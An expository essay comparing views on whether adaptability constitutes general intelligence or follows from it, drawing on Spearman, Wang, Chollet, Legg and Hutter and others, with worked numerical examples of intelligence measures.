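# Whether adaptability is part of general intelligence or a consequence of it

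## What "adaptability" and "general intelligence" mean

Psychologists and artificial-intelligence researchers use "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets a person, animal or machine do well at many kinds of problem, whereas a pocket calculator does well at only one. Adaptability is a system's capacity to change so that it does better in conditions it did not already fit. People have both, which makes it easy to treat them as one thing. Some theorists think they are the same, or at least that a system must be able to adapt to new conditions to count as generally intelligent. Others think general intelligence is success across many kinds of problem and that adaptability follows from it, and a third group sees no necessary connection. Bacteria come up often in the argument because they adapt extremely well, but few people would call them generally intelligent.

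A good part of the disagreement comes from words with more than one everyday sense.

### Adapted, adapting, adaptable

Being adapted is a fit with one's surroundings, adapting is a process, and adaptability is a capacity that may go unused for years. A cactus on a dry windowsill is adapted because its thick stem suits a place with little water, and it doesn't have to do anything more. A driver who has just moved from France to Britain is adapting for the week or so it takes her to stop drifting towards the right-hand lane. A supply teacher who can get a class working by ten o'clock in any school in the county is adaptable, even on days when nobody calls her in.

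The fit can exist without the capacity. If the owner of the cactus starts watering it every day, it rots.

Psychologists sometimes use the word more broadly. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* (Sternberg and Karami, 2021) distinguishes a narrow sense of adaptation, in which people change their behaviour to fit their surroundings, from a broad sense that also includes changing the surroundings or leaving for better ones. Someone who quits a bad job has adapted in the broad sense even if nothing about them has changed. Sternberg's theory of "adaptive intelligence" builds on the broad sense, but only the narrow sense matches the definition above, which requires the system itself to change.

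A system can change in at least three ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what changes. In regulation, a built-in control loop changes the system's present state. For example, a person sweats on a hot afternoon and stops in the evening, but is otherwise the same as before. In learning, experience changes the individual, so a child who burns her hand on a stove treats stoves differently for years. In evolution, selection changes a lineage, or line of descent. The moths around nineteenth-century Manchester turned from pale to dark over some decades because birds ate more of the pale ones on the sooty trees, though no single moth changed color.

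Biologists who study behaviour draw nearly the same line between regulation and learning. *Categorizing experience-based foraging plasticity in mites* separates immediate changes, which use a neural network the animal already has, from delayed changes after experience, which take time because the animal must first build the network and consolidate the memory. Evolution is usually slower still, taking centuries to millennia in animals according to *Conservation Biology and Reproduction in a Time of Developmental Plasticity*. But speed distinguishes these processes only roughly. A lineage that breeds every hour can evolve in less time than a person needs to learn a skill such as the violin, and *Plasticity as a developing trait* describes a continuum of time scales with no clean breaks.

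It is unclear whether regulation counts as adapting. The maker of a thermostat has already provided for every temperature in its range, so a cold night may not count as a condition the thermostat "did not already fit". *Is Adaptivity a Core Property of Intelligent Systems?*, by the computer scientists ElSaid, Desell and Krutz, discusses a similar case, a lamp that switches itself on when somebody enters the room. Two of them were willing to call the lamp intelligent, but the third would not call anything intelligent if it was wholly pre-programmed and never modified its own state or behaviour. They agreed that adaptivity hardly matters to such a lamp and that a humanoid robot doing human jobs could not manage without it, and they answered the question in their title with "it depends". Adaptability is nearly everywhere if regulation counts as adapting, and much rarer if adapting requires learning.

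### Generality and capability

Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, and generality is the number of different kinds of task it can do. A chess program that beats the world champion but can do nothing else has very high capability and almost no generality. An office junior who can file, answer the phone, book a train and unjam the printer has more generality, though none of those tasks is hard.

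One common way to measure generality is to set a performance threshold and count the tasks on which a system meets it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a definition of this kind. The lowest level of its scale is an agent that masters a single game but cannot transfer the skill even to a closely related one.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, went further and gave each property its own formula. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Capability is the area under that curve:

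Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S, where S = √(2M − Ψ²) is the "spread" and M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh. M grows when the agent's successes lie among the harder tasks. The spread is zero when an agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, and it grows as the agent's successes and failures mix.

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it has a capability of 5. Its M is 12.5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves every task only up to difficulty 2 has a capability of 2 and also has infinite generality. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), an earlier paper on the same idea, uses this pair to show that two systems can be equally general even when one is more capable. An agent that solves half of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10 also has a capability of 5, but its M is 25, its spread is √(50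 − 25) = 5, and its generality is only 0.2.

Capability and generality also differ in real test results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 48 people and 12 computer programs on continuing series of letters. Two of the programs, built around arithmetic progressions, scored very well on capability but below most of the people on generality. They could solve some difficult series of their own type but missed easy series of other types.

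The formula measures how evenly an agent succeeds within a given set of tasks, but whoever chooses the set determines how broad it is. An agent that solves every maze up to a certain size would count as perfectly general on a test made only of mazes.

General intelligence can also be defined by what a system can do now or by what it could learn to do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the first "actual" and the second "potential", and they tested only the actual kind. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) similarly divides definitions of artificial general intelligence into "can it do X" and "can it learn to do X". A newborn baby does badly by the first standard but extremely well by the second. The distinction is not sharp, though, because learning can itself count as a task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that one widely used scheme (Morris and colleagues, 2023) includes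 learning new skills among the tasks a general system performs, so some adaptability counts toward generality as part of breadth.

### How psychology came to use both ideas

The two ideas entered psychology separately. The idea of general intelligence came from a pattern in school marks. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman collected schoolchildren's marks, rankings and scores on simple tests of the senses, and calculated how closely each set of results tracked the others. (A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) At one preparatory school, Classics correlated with French at 0.83, with mathematics at 0.70 and with music at 0.63. The ability to tell two musical tones apart correlated more closely with Classics, at 0.66, than with music, at 0.40.

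Every correlation in the table was positive. Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on one common function "(or group of functions)" in different amounts, and that each also has something specific to itself. He put the ratio of common to specific at 99 to 1 for Classics, 49 to 51 for music and 19 to 81 for judging weights. He left open what the common function was. Psychologists now call it g, the general factor.

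g describes how test scores correlate across a population. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the population has a strong g, but it may still contain a few extreme specialists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that one cannot infer from g how general a particular individual is. The correlations also do not establish what causes them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) recounts critics' objection that the statistical method behind g shows that a single common cause is possible but cannot rule out other arrangements that would produce the same scores. One reply is to treat g as shorthand for the correlations.

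In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, in which leading psychologists said what they took intelligence to be. Several of their definitions involved adaptation. Rudolf Pintner defined intelligence as the individual's ability "to adapt himself adequately to relatively new situations in life", and added that this seemed to include "getting along well in all sorts of situations". The first phrase is about adaptability and the second is about breadth, but Pintner evidently saw no conflict between them. A century later Hernández-Orallo and colleagues opened their paper on generality with only the second phrase.

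S. S. Colvin, another contributor, thought that "mental adaptability to environment" was too broad because it covered the instincts of ants and wasps, and he remarked that some psychologists even spoke of the psychic life of micro-organisms. He preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn. Lewis Terman passed on a complaint that the German psychologist William Stern's definition of intelligence, general adaptability to new problems and conditions, did not indicate which kinds of adaptation are worth more than others. E. L. Thorndike argued that a measure should be called "general" only if it samples widely enough among kinds of material and mental operation, and he thought that some of his colleagues had claimed more generality for their tests than they could justify.

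Colvin also pointed out that intelligence tests mostly record what people have already learned, such as vocabulary or arithmetic. They measure the ability to learn only if everyone taking them has had the same chance to learn the material. Otherwise, a broad range of correct answers is evidence of breadth but provides little evidence of adaptability.

### What it could mean for one to be part of the other

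People who call adaptability "intrinsic" to general intelligence may mean any of five things, and different evidence counts against each.

- Adaptability is the whole of generality. The traditional definition of a Cockney has this form: a Cockney is a person born within the sound of Bow Bells, and there is nothing more to it. One adaptable thing that is not general would sink this claim, and so would one general thing that cannot adapt.
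- It is a necessary part, as flour is of bread. Only a general thing that cannot adapt would sink this.
- It is the usual cause, as the heat of an oven is for bread. The claim survives exceptions (some bread is steamed), and testing it takes evidence about which came first.
- It is an effect, like the smell in the kitchen. Here too the order of events matters, and it should run the other way.
- It is a sign, like the queue outside the bakery. For this it is enough that the two usually occur together.

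Arguments most often go wrong in moving from the first claim to the second. A necessary condition is one that a thing cannot do without, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary for human life, but they are not sufficient, since plenty of places have both and no people. Likewise, flour is necessary for bread even though pancakes contain flour and are not bread.

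Telling a necessary part from an unfailing effect is harder. If every general system ever found turned out to be adaptable, that would fit both the view that adaptability is part of generality and the view that it always follows from generality. Counting cases therefore cannot decide between the two views, and one has to ask which property explains the other. Medieval philosophers called a property that always follows in this way a *proprium*. Bassford's *Essence, Effluence, & Emanation* explains that a proprium is natural to a thing and "flows from" its essence without belonging to the essence. The stock example was the capacity for laughter, which on the traditional account follows from being a rational animal but is not part of the definition of a human being.

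Part of the remaining question is a choice about how to use a word. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to this subject. Carnap held that an exact definition of a vague everyday concept should be judged by whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals, rather than by whether it is right. A satisfactory definition is close enough to ordinary use, exact, simple, and fruitful for science. Carnap had found that scholars who disagreed about "probability" were talking about two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the frequency of an event in the long run. People who disagree about "general intelligence" may well be doing the same, with some talking about what a system can do and others about what it can learn. Claims about causes and effects are different because evidence can show them to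 be false.

There are three main positions on how adaptability relates to generality. On the constitutive view, adaptability is part or all of generality, so a machine with a thousand skills and no way to acquire another would lack something that general intelligence requires. On the consequence view, generality is only breadth of success, and broad systems turn out to be adaptable because it is hard to succeed in very many different environments without adjusting to them. On the separate-properties view, either can occur without the other. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) apply this last view to humans in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They think humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for but are not general at all.

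## The view that generality consists in adaptability

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has defended a detailed version of the constitutive view since the 1990s. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He doesn't add the word "general" to "intelligence". On his account, the founders of AI wanted a general thinking machine, the field later settled for useful tools, and people who still wanted such a machine had to find a new name for it, "artificial general intelligence".

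### Adapting with too little knowledge and too little time

Wang develops his definition by criticizing a more obvious one, that a system is intelligent if it can solve hard problems. It isn't clear which problems should count. If all of them do, a payroll program is intelligent and the word means no more than "automation". If only problems that require a human mind count, each one stops counting once a computer solves it, and AI becomes, in a phrase Wang quotes, "whatever hasn't been done yet". People also tend not to call a program intelligent if it finds its answer by trying every possibility, however good the answer is. Wang concludes from this that intelligence has to do with how a system finds its solutions.

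He judges definitions by Carnap's four standards, as Chen does. He thinks no working definition of intelligence is correct, including his own, though some serve better than others.

A system has sufficient knowledge for a given problem if it has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can carry out that procedure, which mostly depends on having enough time. A program that sorts a list of names has both. A chess computer has sufficient knowledge in principle, since it could play out every possible game to the end, but it has nowhere near enough time to do so. Someone deciding whether to get married lacks both sufficient knowledge and sufficient resources.

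Wang requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open. A vet alone on night duty meets all three requirements. She is finite because she can remember and do only so much. She works in real time because animals may arrive at any moment, and a correct diagnosis is useless if it comes after the animal has died. She is open because people may bring in anything, including a species she has never treated, and she has to respond reasonably. She can do some jobs, such as clipping a claw, perfectly well with what she already knows. Wang allows for these, since he means his assumption to describe the situation as a whole rather than every job in it, but he doesn't think they require intelligence.

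One could object that if the vet cures the strange animal, she must have had sufficient knowledge after all. Wang answers that she lacked it when she started.

By "adaptation" Wang means that a system uses its past experience to predict what is coming and allocates its limited resources among unlimited demands. The change must happen within one system's lifetime and depend on its experience, so evolution does not count. An attempt to adapt counts even if it fails. Suppose a commuter notices that the 8:05 always leaves late and starts turning up at 8:10. One Monday it leaves on time and she misses it. She has adapted in Wang's sense, because her past experience justified the change, even though she is now worse off. Adaptability usually means a capacity to change so as to do better. Wang's version is weaker because it requires only that the system change in the way its experience supports.

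Openness makes this an account of general intelligence. A spam filter learns from experience with limited memory and time, but it accepts only one kind of task. An intelligent system in Wang's sense has to accept any task that someone can present in a form it can take as input. The definition therefore includes breadth as the range of tasks the system may have to face, but Wang doesn't say how many of them it has to succeed at.

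### The slope of the curve

Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which he calls instinct in animals and computation in machines. *Intelligence defined*, a section of his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, describes an instinctive system as one that always gives the same solution to the same problem, as a conventional program does. In an intelligent system, the solution changes as the system gains experience.

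Instinct is often better than intelligence. If an environment never changes, or changes in a regular cycle, a fixed system is simpler and more efficient, and according to the next section, *Intelligence as adaptation*, flexibility there can only do harm. If an environment is completely unpredictable, neither a fixed system nor a flexible one works. Intelligence is useful only when the environment changes, but not too fast or too radically for experience to be some guide. So Wang readily accepts that an unintelligent machine may outperform an intelligent one.

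In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) uses a graph to distinguish intelligence from skill. The curve S(t) is a system's problem-solving score at time t, and its slope S′(t) is the rate at which the score is changing. A conventional program has a flat line, so S′(t) = 0. Most machine-learning systems improve during training and then level off, so S′(t) starts out positive and falls to zero. A system that never stops adapting keeps a roughly constant positive slope. Wang identifies intelligence with the slope and calls the height of the curve "skill" or "expertise".

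Suppose that system A scores 80 points on some broad test every day, while system B scores 10 on day 0 and gains 5 points a day:

S_A(t) = 80, so S′_A(t) = 0

S_B(t) = 10 + 5t, so S′_B(t) = 5

The two are level when 10 + 5t = 80, which is on day 14. Until then, A is the better choice for anyone with a problem to solve. But on Wang's view B is more intelligent from day 0, and day 14 has no special importance. A has no intelligence at all on this view, because its slope is zero.

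Wang argues that tests of human intelligence have worked in much the same way. The original intelligence quotient was a child's mental age divided by her actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Babies start out with very similar abilities, so a child who can do more at ten has probably learned faster. The height of the curve is therefore a fair guide to its slope in people, but not in computers, because an engineer can build in the 80 points on the first day. Colvin's warning about tests of what people have already learned applies far more strongly to machines.

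The graph is a simplification, because B's slope also depends on what B practises on, and 5 points near the bottom of a test are usually easier to gain than 5 near the top. Nor is a steep slope necessarily a sign of generality, since a program that gets better every day at chess and nothing else has one. Wang recommends diverse test problems that don't depend on a particular subject, and he accepts that any selection of problems will bias the result, so a fair comparison takes many tests. The slope can measure generality only if the score covers a broad range of tasks.

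Wang's definition has a fair amount of support. In *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), Bowen Xu, also at Temple, describes it as well accepted, though he adds that many people object to it. He cites as evidence of acceptance a survey on how to define intelligence, reported in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018). But the respondents selected themselves. An invitation on the website of CPS-VO, a research network, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, asked for opinions from a cross-section of professionals, and anyone interested could answer. Someone can also agree with the definition because it names an important part of intelligence, without believing that it covers all of it.

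### Chollet and the price of a skill

Like Wang, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, considers skill a poor measure of intelligence, but he objects that developers can produce it too easily. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet explains that a system's skill at a task depends heavily on its prior knowledge and practice. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can give almost any level of skill to a system that is very poor at learning. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across some range of tasks.

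Efficiency has to be measured against something, and he names three quantities. Priors are what the system already has when it first meets the task. Experience is what it goes through while learning. Generalization difficulty is roughly how far the situations on which one tests the system differ from those on which it practised. Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training, but the part that matters here is a fraction:

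efficiency on one task ∝ generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

For example, two people might learn a new card game whose generalization difficulty is 10, in some suitable unit. The first has played bridge for years, so her relevant priors are 40, and she masters the game with 10 units of experience. The second has hardly played cards, so his priors are 5, and he needs 20 units of experience to reach the same standard. Her efficiency is 10/(40 + 10) = 0.2 and his is 10/(5 + 20) = 0.4. On this measure he showed twice the intelligence, even though she needed only half as much experience. She would have scored higher on Wang's slope, which doesn't account for priors.

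On this view, skill is a product of intelligence, as a novel is the product of a novelist. A bookshop contains more novels than any novelist has written, but it can't write them. This seems to me a strong reason not to infer the ability to learn from a display of skills, however many skills are displayed.

It is a weaker reason for denying that the bookshop is general at all. Someone looking for a book on bees, a thriller and an atlas will do better there than at the novelist's house. Chollet's definition accounts for this kind of breadth only through the range of tasks over which efficiency is measured, so that a narrow range makes for a narrow intelligence. He also tends to treat breadth and adaptability as a pair. He writes that nearly all definitions of intelligence contain two ideas, skill at particular tasks and "generality and adaptation". He finds the second in Legg and Hutter's phrase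 about achieving goals "in a wide range of environments", which mentions breadth but not adaptation.

Wang notes that Chollet's definition overlaps with his own, though he thinks that ARC, the set of visual puzzles Chollet designed to test for intelligence, depends too much on vision. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one of the two speakers doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That would make adaptability a sign of intelligence, which is a much weaker claim than the constitutive view.

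### Whether novelty requires adaptability

So far the case rests mostly on which systems people are willing to call intelligent. Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University adds an argument based on what the world is like. It appears under the heading "Novelty Demands Generality" in his commentary on Wang, *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020).

A person walking through a city for an hour meets so many interacting things that nobody could work out every combination beforehand and store the right responses in a table. Today's walk may resemble yesterday's but always differs in some details, so the walker always lacks some knowledge and has to produce it on the spot, with limited time and energy. Thórisson concludes that a single agent can cope with the world's unknown variety over a lifetime only if it keeps figuring things out, and he praises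 Wang for building his definition around this activity.

The argument rules out the table, but a fixed system can also follow rules. A pocket calculator does, and it can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before with no lasting change to itself. To show that a fixed system can't be general, Thórisson would need situations that no fixed set of rules covers, not just situations that nobody has listed. Cities probably do produce them, since streets close, shops get new owners and slang changes. But this is a claim about cities, and a theorist who equates generality with breadth can accept it as an explanation of why broad systems turn out to be adaptable. Thórisson also partly assumes his conclusion, because he ranks agents for generality by how well they handle variety, complexity *and novelty*.

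He does find Wang's word "adaptation" too loose, since even sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket. He adds that the adaptation must be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent, or somebody else, can put arbitrary conditions on it. Unlike sand, a person can set herself a condition, such as washing the dishes without breaking any or washing them before noon, and meet it.

Xu takes as an axiom the central claim of the constitutive view, that any intelligent information system can learn. He considers this too intuitive to need much argument, but it won't persuade anyone who already doubts it. His definition of adapting is stricter than Wang's because it requires both some directed change inside the system and a tendency for performance to improve while the environment is fairly stable. He defines general intelligence as the ability to adapt, with limited computing resources and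 according to certain principles, to an *open* environment, meaning one with no set limit on the problems that may come up. He leaves the principles for other researchers to specify.

He does give a reason for starting from adaptability. A system that can adapt to an open environment can learn a wide range of tasks, but a system that solves a wide range of tasks may be unable to learn, because programmers may have told it how to do every one. If so, adaptability leads to breadth but not the reverse. This is perhaps the best argument for treating adaptability as more basic, but the breadth it leads to is only potential. Like the newborn baby, a system that has just been switched on has not yet learned any of these tasks.

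Xu accepts that, under his axiom, a microbe may be intelligent if it can learn, and a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence while it is training but not afterwards, when people are using it. Large language models are harder to classify because they can learn a task from examples in their input while their stored parameters stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. Whether that is enough for Xu depends on whether a change that lasts only as long as the conversation counts as a change in the system.

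### Bennett's definition and breadth

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also defines intelligence in terms of adaptation and takes Wang's definition as a starting point. His standard for artificial general intelligence is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He also gives a rule for comparing two systems. If T_A is the set of tasks that A completes and T_B the set that B completes, then A is more adaptable than B if

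T_B ⊂ T_A

so that A completes everything B does and something else besides.

Read literally, this is a definition of breadth. A calculator that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides completes all the tasks of a machine that only adds, and more. By Bennett's rule it is more adaptable, though neither machine has ever adapted to anything. (The rule also leaves many pairs unranked. If one person can cook and drive and another can cook and swim, neither set contains the other.)

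Bennett evidently means more than this, because he says that his definition also covers the speed of adapting and the energy it takes. Speed and energy can make a difference only if limits on them are part of the task. Learning the way to the station in two tries would then be a different task from learning it in two hundred, and a quick learner would complete both while a slow one would complete only the second. If the set includes enough tasks like these, the calculator no longer does well.

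Even so, the rule ranks systems by the range of tasks they complete, so Bennett's definition makes adaptability and breadth the same thing. That breadth is of present ability if the tasks are things like adding, and of potential ability if they are things like learning a route. If "more adaptable" means "completes more tasks", the statement that adaptable systems are broad is true by definition, and no experiment could support it or count against it. A theorist who thinks that generality is only breadth could also accept Bennett's ranking and object only to the label.

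Bennett also argues, independently of this, that adaptability is a property of program, body and environment together. The same program may succeed in one machine and fail in another, and the surroundings, including the people who judge the outcome, determine what counts as success. On this view, software cannot be called adaptable or unadaptable until its machine and environment are specified.

### Learning as one part among several

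A more modest version of the constitutive view holds that the ability to learn is only one of the things a general system must have. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues (2023), is an example. It grades systems by their performance and the range of tasks they cover, and it includes learning new skills among those tasks. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Microsoft's 2023 paper on GPT-4, likewise lists the ability to learn from experience alongside reasoning and planning.

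Xu objects that Morris and colleagues overlook how a system acquires its abilities, so the best way to meet their criteria might be to write a separate solution for every problem and install all the solutions on one computer. This isn't quite fair, because a computer with ten thousand separate solutions and no way to acquire more would fail the criterion about learning new skills. But it would fail only that criterion and might do extremely well on the others.

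When general intelligence is defined as a list of abilities, the importance of adaptability depends on how the abilities are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), divide general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, one of which is long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. A system that was perfect in every other respect but could store nothing would score 90%. If general intelligence requires a full score, the ability to store what one learns is necessary, and the system isn't general. If generality is a matter of degree, the system is 90% of the way there, and strength in other abilities can largely make up for the inability to learn.

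Many researchers seem to think of intelligence as a list of criteria. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers which of ten criteria were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". The most common choices were generalization (86%), adaptability and reasoning (83% each), and the acquisition of knowledge (79%). Answers about generalization and adaptability correlated more strongly than those about any other two criteria (0.451). These figures imply that about 77% of the respondents chose both, 9% chose generalization but not adaptability, and 6% chose adaptability but not generalization.

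The survey gives less support than it appears to for the claim that researchers regard adaptability and generalization as two properties, because the questionnaire had already separated them and its definitions overlap. It described adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, and generalization as successfully handling new types of data and situations, and neither description requires the system to change. The answers do suggest that few researchers would accept adaptability as the whole of intelligence, since most of them also chose reasoning and several other things.

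The modest version is easier to defend because it allows that something can be adaptable without being general, as many people think bacteria are.

### The skill that needs no more learning

If intelligence is adaptation, it is unclear what happens to it once a system has nothing left to adapt to. A surgeon who has tied the same knot ten thousand times is no longer learning anything when she ties it, and doesn't need to. She was adapting when she tied it badly as a student, but it would be strange to say that her knot-tying became less intelligent as it improved.

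Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, reports an objection of this kind from the computer scientist Daniel Schlegel. Schlegel observes that once someone understands a thing so well that they no longer need to adapt, "it isn't an intelligent action anymore". He adds that Wang's definition would imply this if it did not include the word "capacity". But it does, and the surgeon still has the capacity to adapt while she ties the knot, since she will learn to use a new kind of thread if the hospital brings one in.

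The reply handles the case of the surgeon but not that of the knot. Wang would probably not mind, since he already holds that a system doesn't need intelligence for tasks it has sufficient knowledge to do. On Thórisson's similar reading of him, intelligent people do many things by rote, but hardly anyone would call them intelligent if that were all they did. Critics who want to give an expert's performance some credit in itself will find this unsatisfying. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang by Crosby and Shevlin, suggests that success at tasks should count for a little more.

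If intelligence is a capacity, the slope of a system's line on the graph is only evidence of it, and a tester can use that evidence only while the system still has something to learn. Suppose that the test on which B gains 5 points a day has a maximum of 100. B reaches it on day 18, and from then on its line is as flat as A's. If intelligence were the slope itself, B would have lost all of it by reaching the maximum. It is clearly better to say that B is as intelligent as before and needs a harder test.

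A harder case is one where a system loses its ability to learn. Suppose an engineer permanently removes B's on day 14, when both systems score 80 points. B still gives the same answers on its test. By Wang's definition, B was intelligent before the change and isn't afterwards. Wang can accept this, since he has already said the same of A. People who think B is just as intelligent as before, only unable to become more so, are using "intelligent" to describe what a system can do.

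## The view that generality is breadth and adaptability follows

On the consequence view, "general intelligence" describes what a system can do across many environments, and adaptability helps make this possible. The best-known statement of this view comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered about 70 definitions and found three recurring ideas: an agent interacts with an environment, it succeeds at some goal, and it can adapt to different goals and environments. Their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, keeps the first two ideas and replaces the third with breadth. They explain that learning and adapting are "implicit" in it because these capacities enable an agent to succeed in many environments.

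Generality can be compared to the warmth of a house. A house can be warm because it has thick walls, a good boiler or a sunny site, but "warm" doesn't mean having any of these. Where the weather keeps changing, a house that is warm all year almost certainly has some way of regulating its heat, but this follows from how weather and houses work, not from the definition of warmth. Similarly, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call intelligence the "effect" of capacities such as planning and learning from experience. They allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect.

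### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula. They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one head" every time. If they are biased, a sensible player notices after a while and changes her guess.

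The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with the sum running over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the next action, or the odds of each action, for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is one environment, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, counting from the first turn.
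- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights fall quickly as programs get longer. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Collecting a tenth of the possible reward in the first adds about a hundred times as much to an agent's overall score as collecting all of it in the second.

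Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to the measure, because the theorem is about averages in which every problem counts equally and these weights are unequal.

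The formula has no term for adaptation or any other change in the agent, and none for the computing power the agent uses. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits, such as those in Wang's definition, either superfluous or wrong. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

Speed of learning does affect the score, because the reward that an agent misses while finding out what to do lowers V. Suppose that one agent quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns, the first has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up only on turn 640. In the formula, each environment's limit on total reward determines how much early and late rewards count.

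Legg and Hutter then rank some simple agents, mostly by informal argument. They rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. A crude learner ranks higher. It keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, picks that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner can still miss simple patterns, such as when an environment rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time. A version that remembers the last two turns learns that pattern.

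The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no computer could run. At every turn AIXI considers all the environments that fit its history, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the best expected reward. So the top-scoring agent learns, even though the scale's definition doesn't mention learning.

### Ten levers

A smaller example shows why this happens. A machine has ten levers, one of which always pays 1 while the others pay nothing. Each lever is equally likely to be the one that pays, and the agent has 100 pulls. There are ten possible environments, one for each lever that could pay.

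An agent that always pulls the same lever earns 100 in one of the ten environments and nothing in the other nine, so its expected reward is 10. Pulling different levers on a fixed schedule doesn't help, since each pull still has a one-in-ten chance of being rewarded.

Another agent tries each lever in turn until one pays and then stays with it. If the paying lever is the k-th one it tries, it wastes k − 1 pulls and earns 101 − k. The average value of k is 5.5, so it expects

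101 − 5.5 = 95.5

No agent can do better without a hint. The ten environments look exactly alike until a lever has paid or failed to pay, so an agent that ignores its rewards can expect only 10, however carefully its designer chose the levers. Someone who simply wanted the agent with the best average would end up with one that adapts, without ever having asked for adaptability. (A large enough table of responses to every possible run of rewards would pull the same levers. Whether the table would be adapting is a separate problem.)

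Breadth requires adaptation only where an agent cannot tell its environments apart in advance. Suppose a label, such as a colored light, now marks the rewarded lever in each environment. A table matching ten colors to ten levers earns 100 every time without learning, while the searching agent, if it ignores the light, still earns 95.5. The agent that cannot adapt now does better, although the levers and the number of environments are the same.

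The labels have to be very good, though. If the light is wrong one time in ten, the table earns 90 on average. An agent that starts with the lever the light indicates, and searches the others if it doesn't pay, earns 100 when the light is right and an average of 95 when it is wrong:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 95 = 99.5

The table can match an adaptive system only if the labels are never wrong. Few labels in ordinary life are that reliable, so it is more plausible that broad systems usually have to adapt.

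Searching is also worthwhile only if there is enough time for it. With 10 pulls instead of 100, the searching agent's expected reward is 5.5 and the fixed agent's is 1. With a single pull, the expected reward is 0.1 for both.

### A working version of the test

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute Υ exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced the infinite sum with a sample. They generated random programs in a very simple programming language and used each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight.

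They also gave every environment a twin in which all the rewards had the opposite sign, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. Any agent that ignores its rewards must also average zero, however many clever routines it has built in, because it behaves identically in both twins and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. As with the unlabelled levers, the agent can tell which twin it is in only from the rewards.

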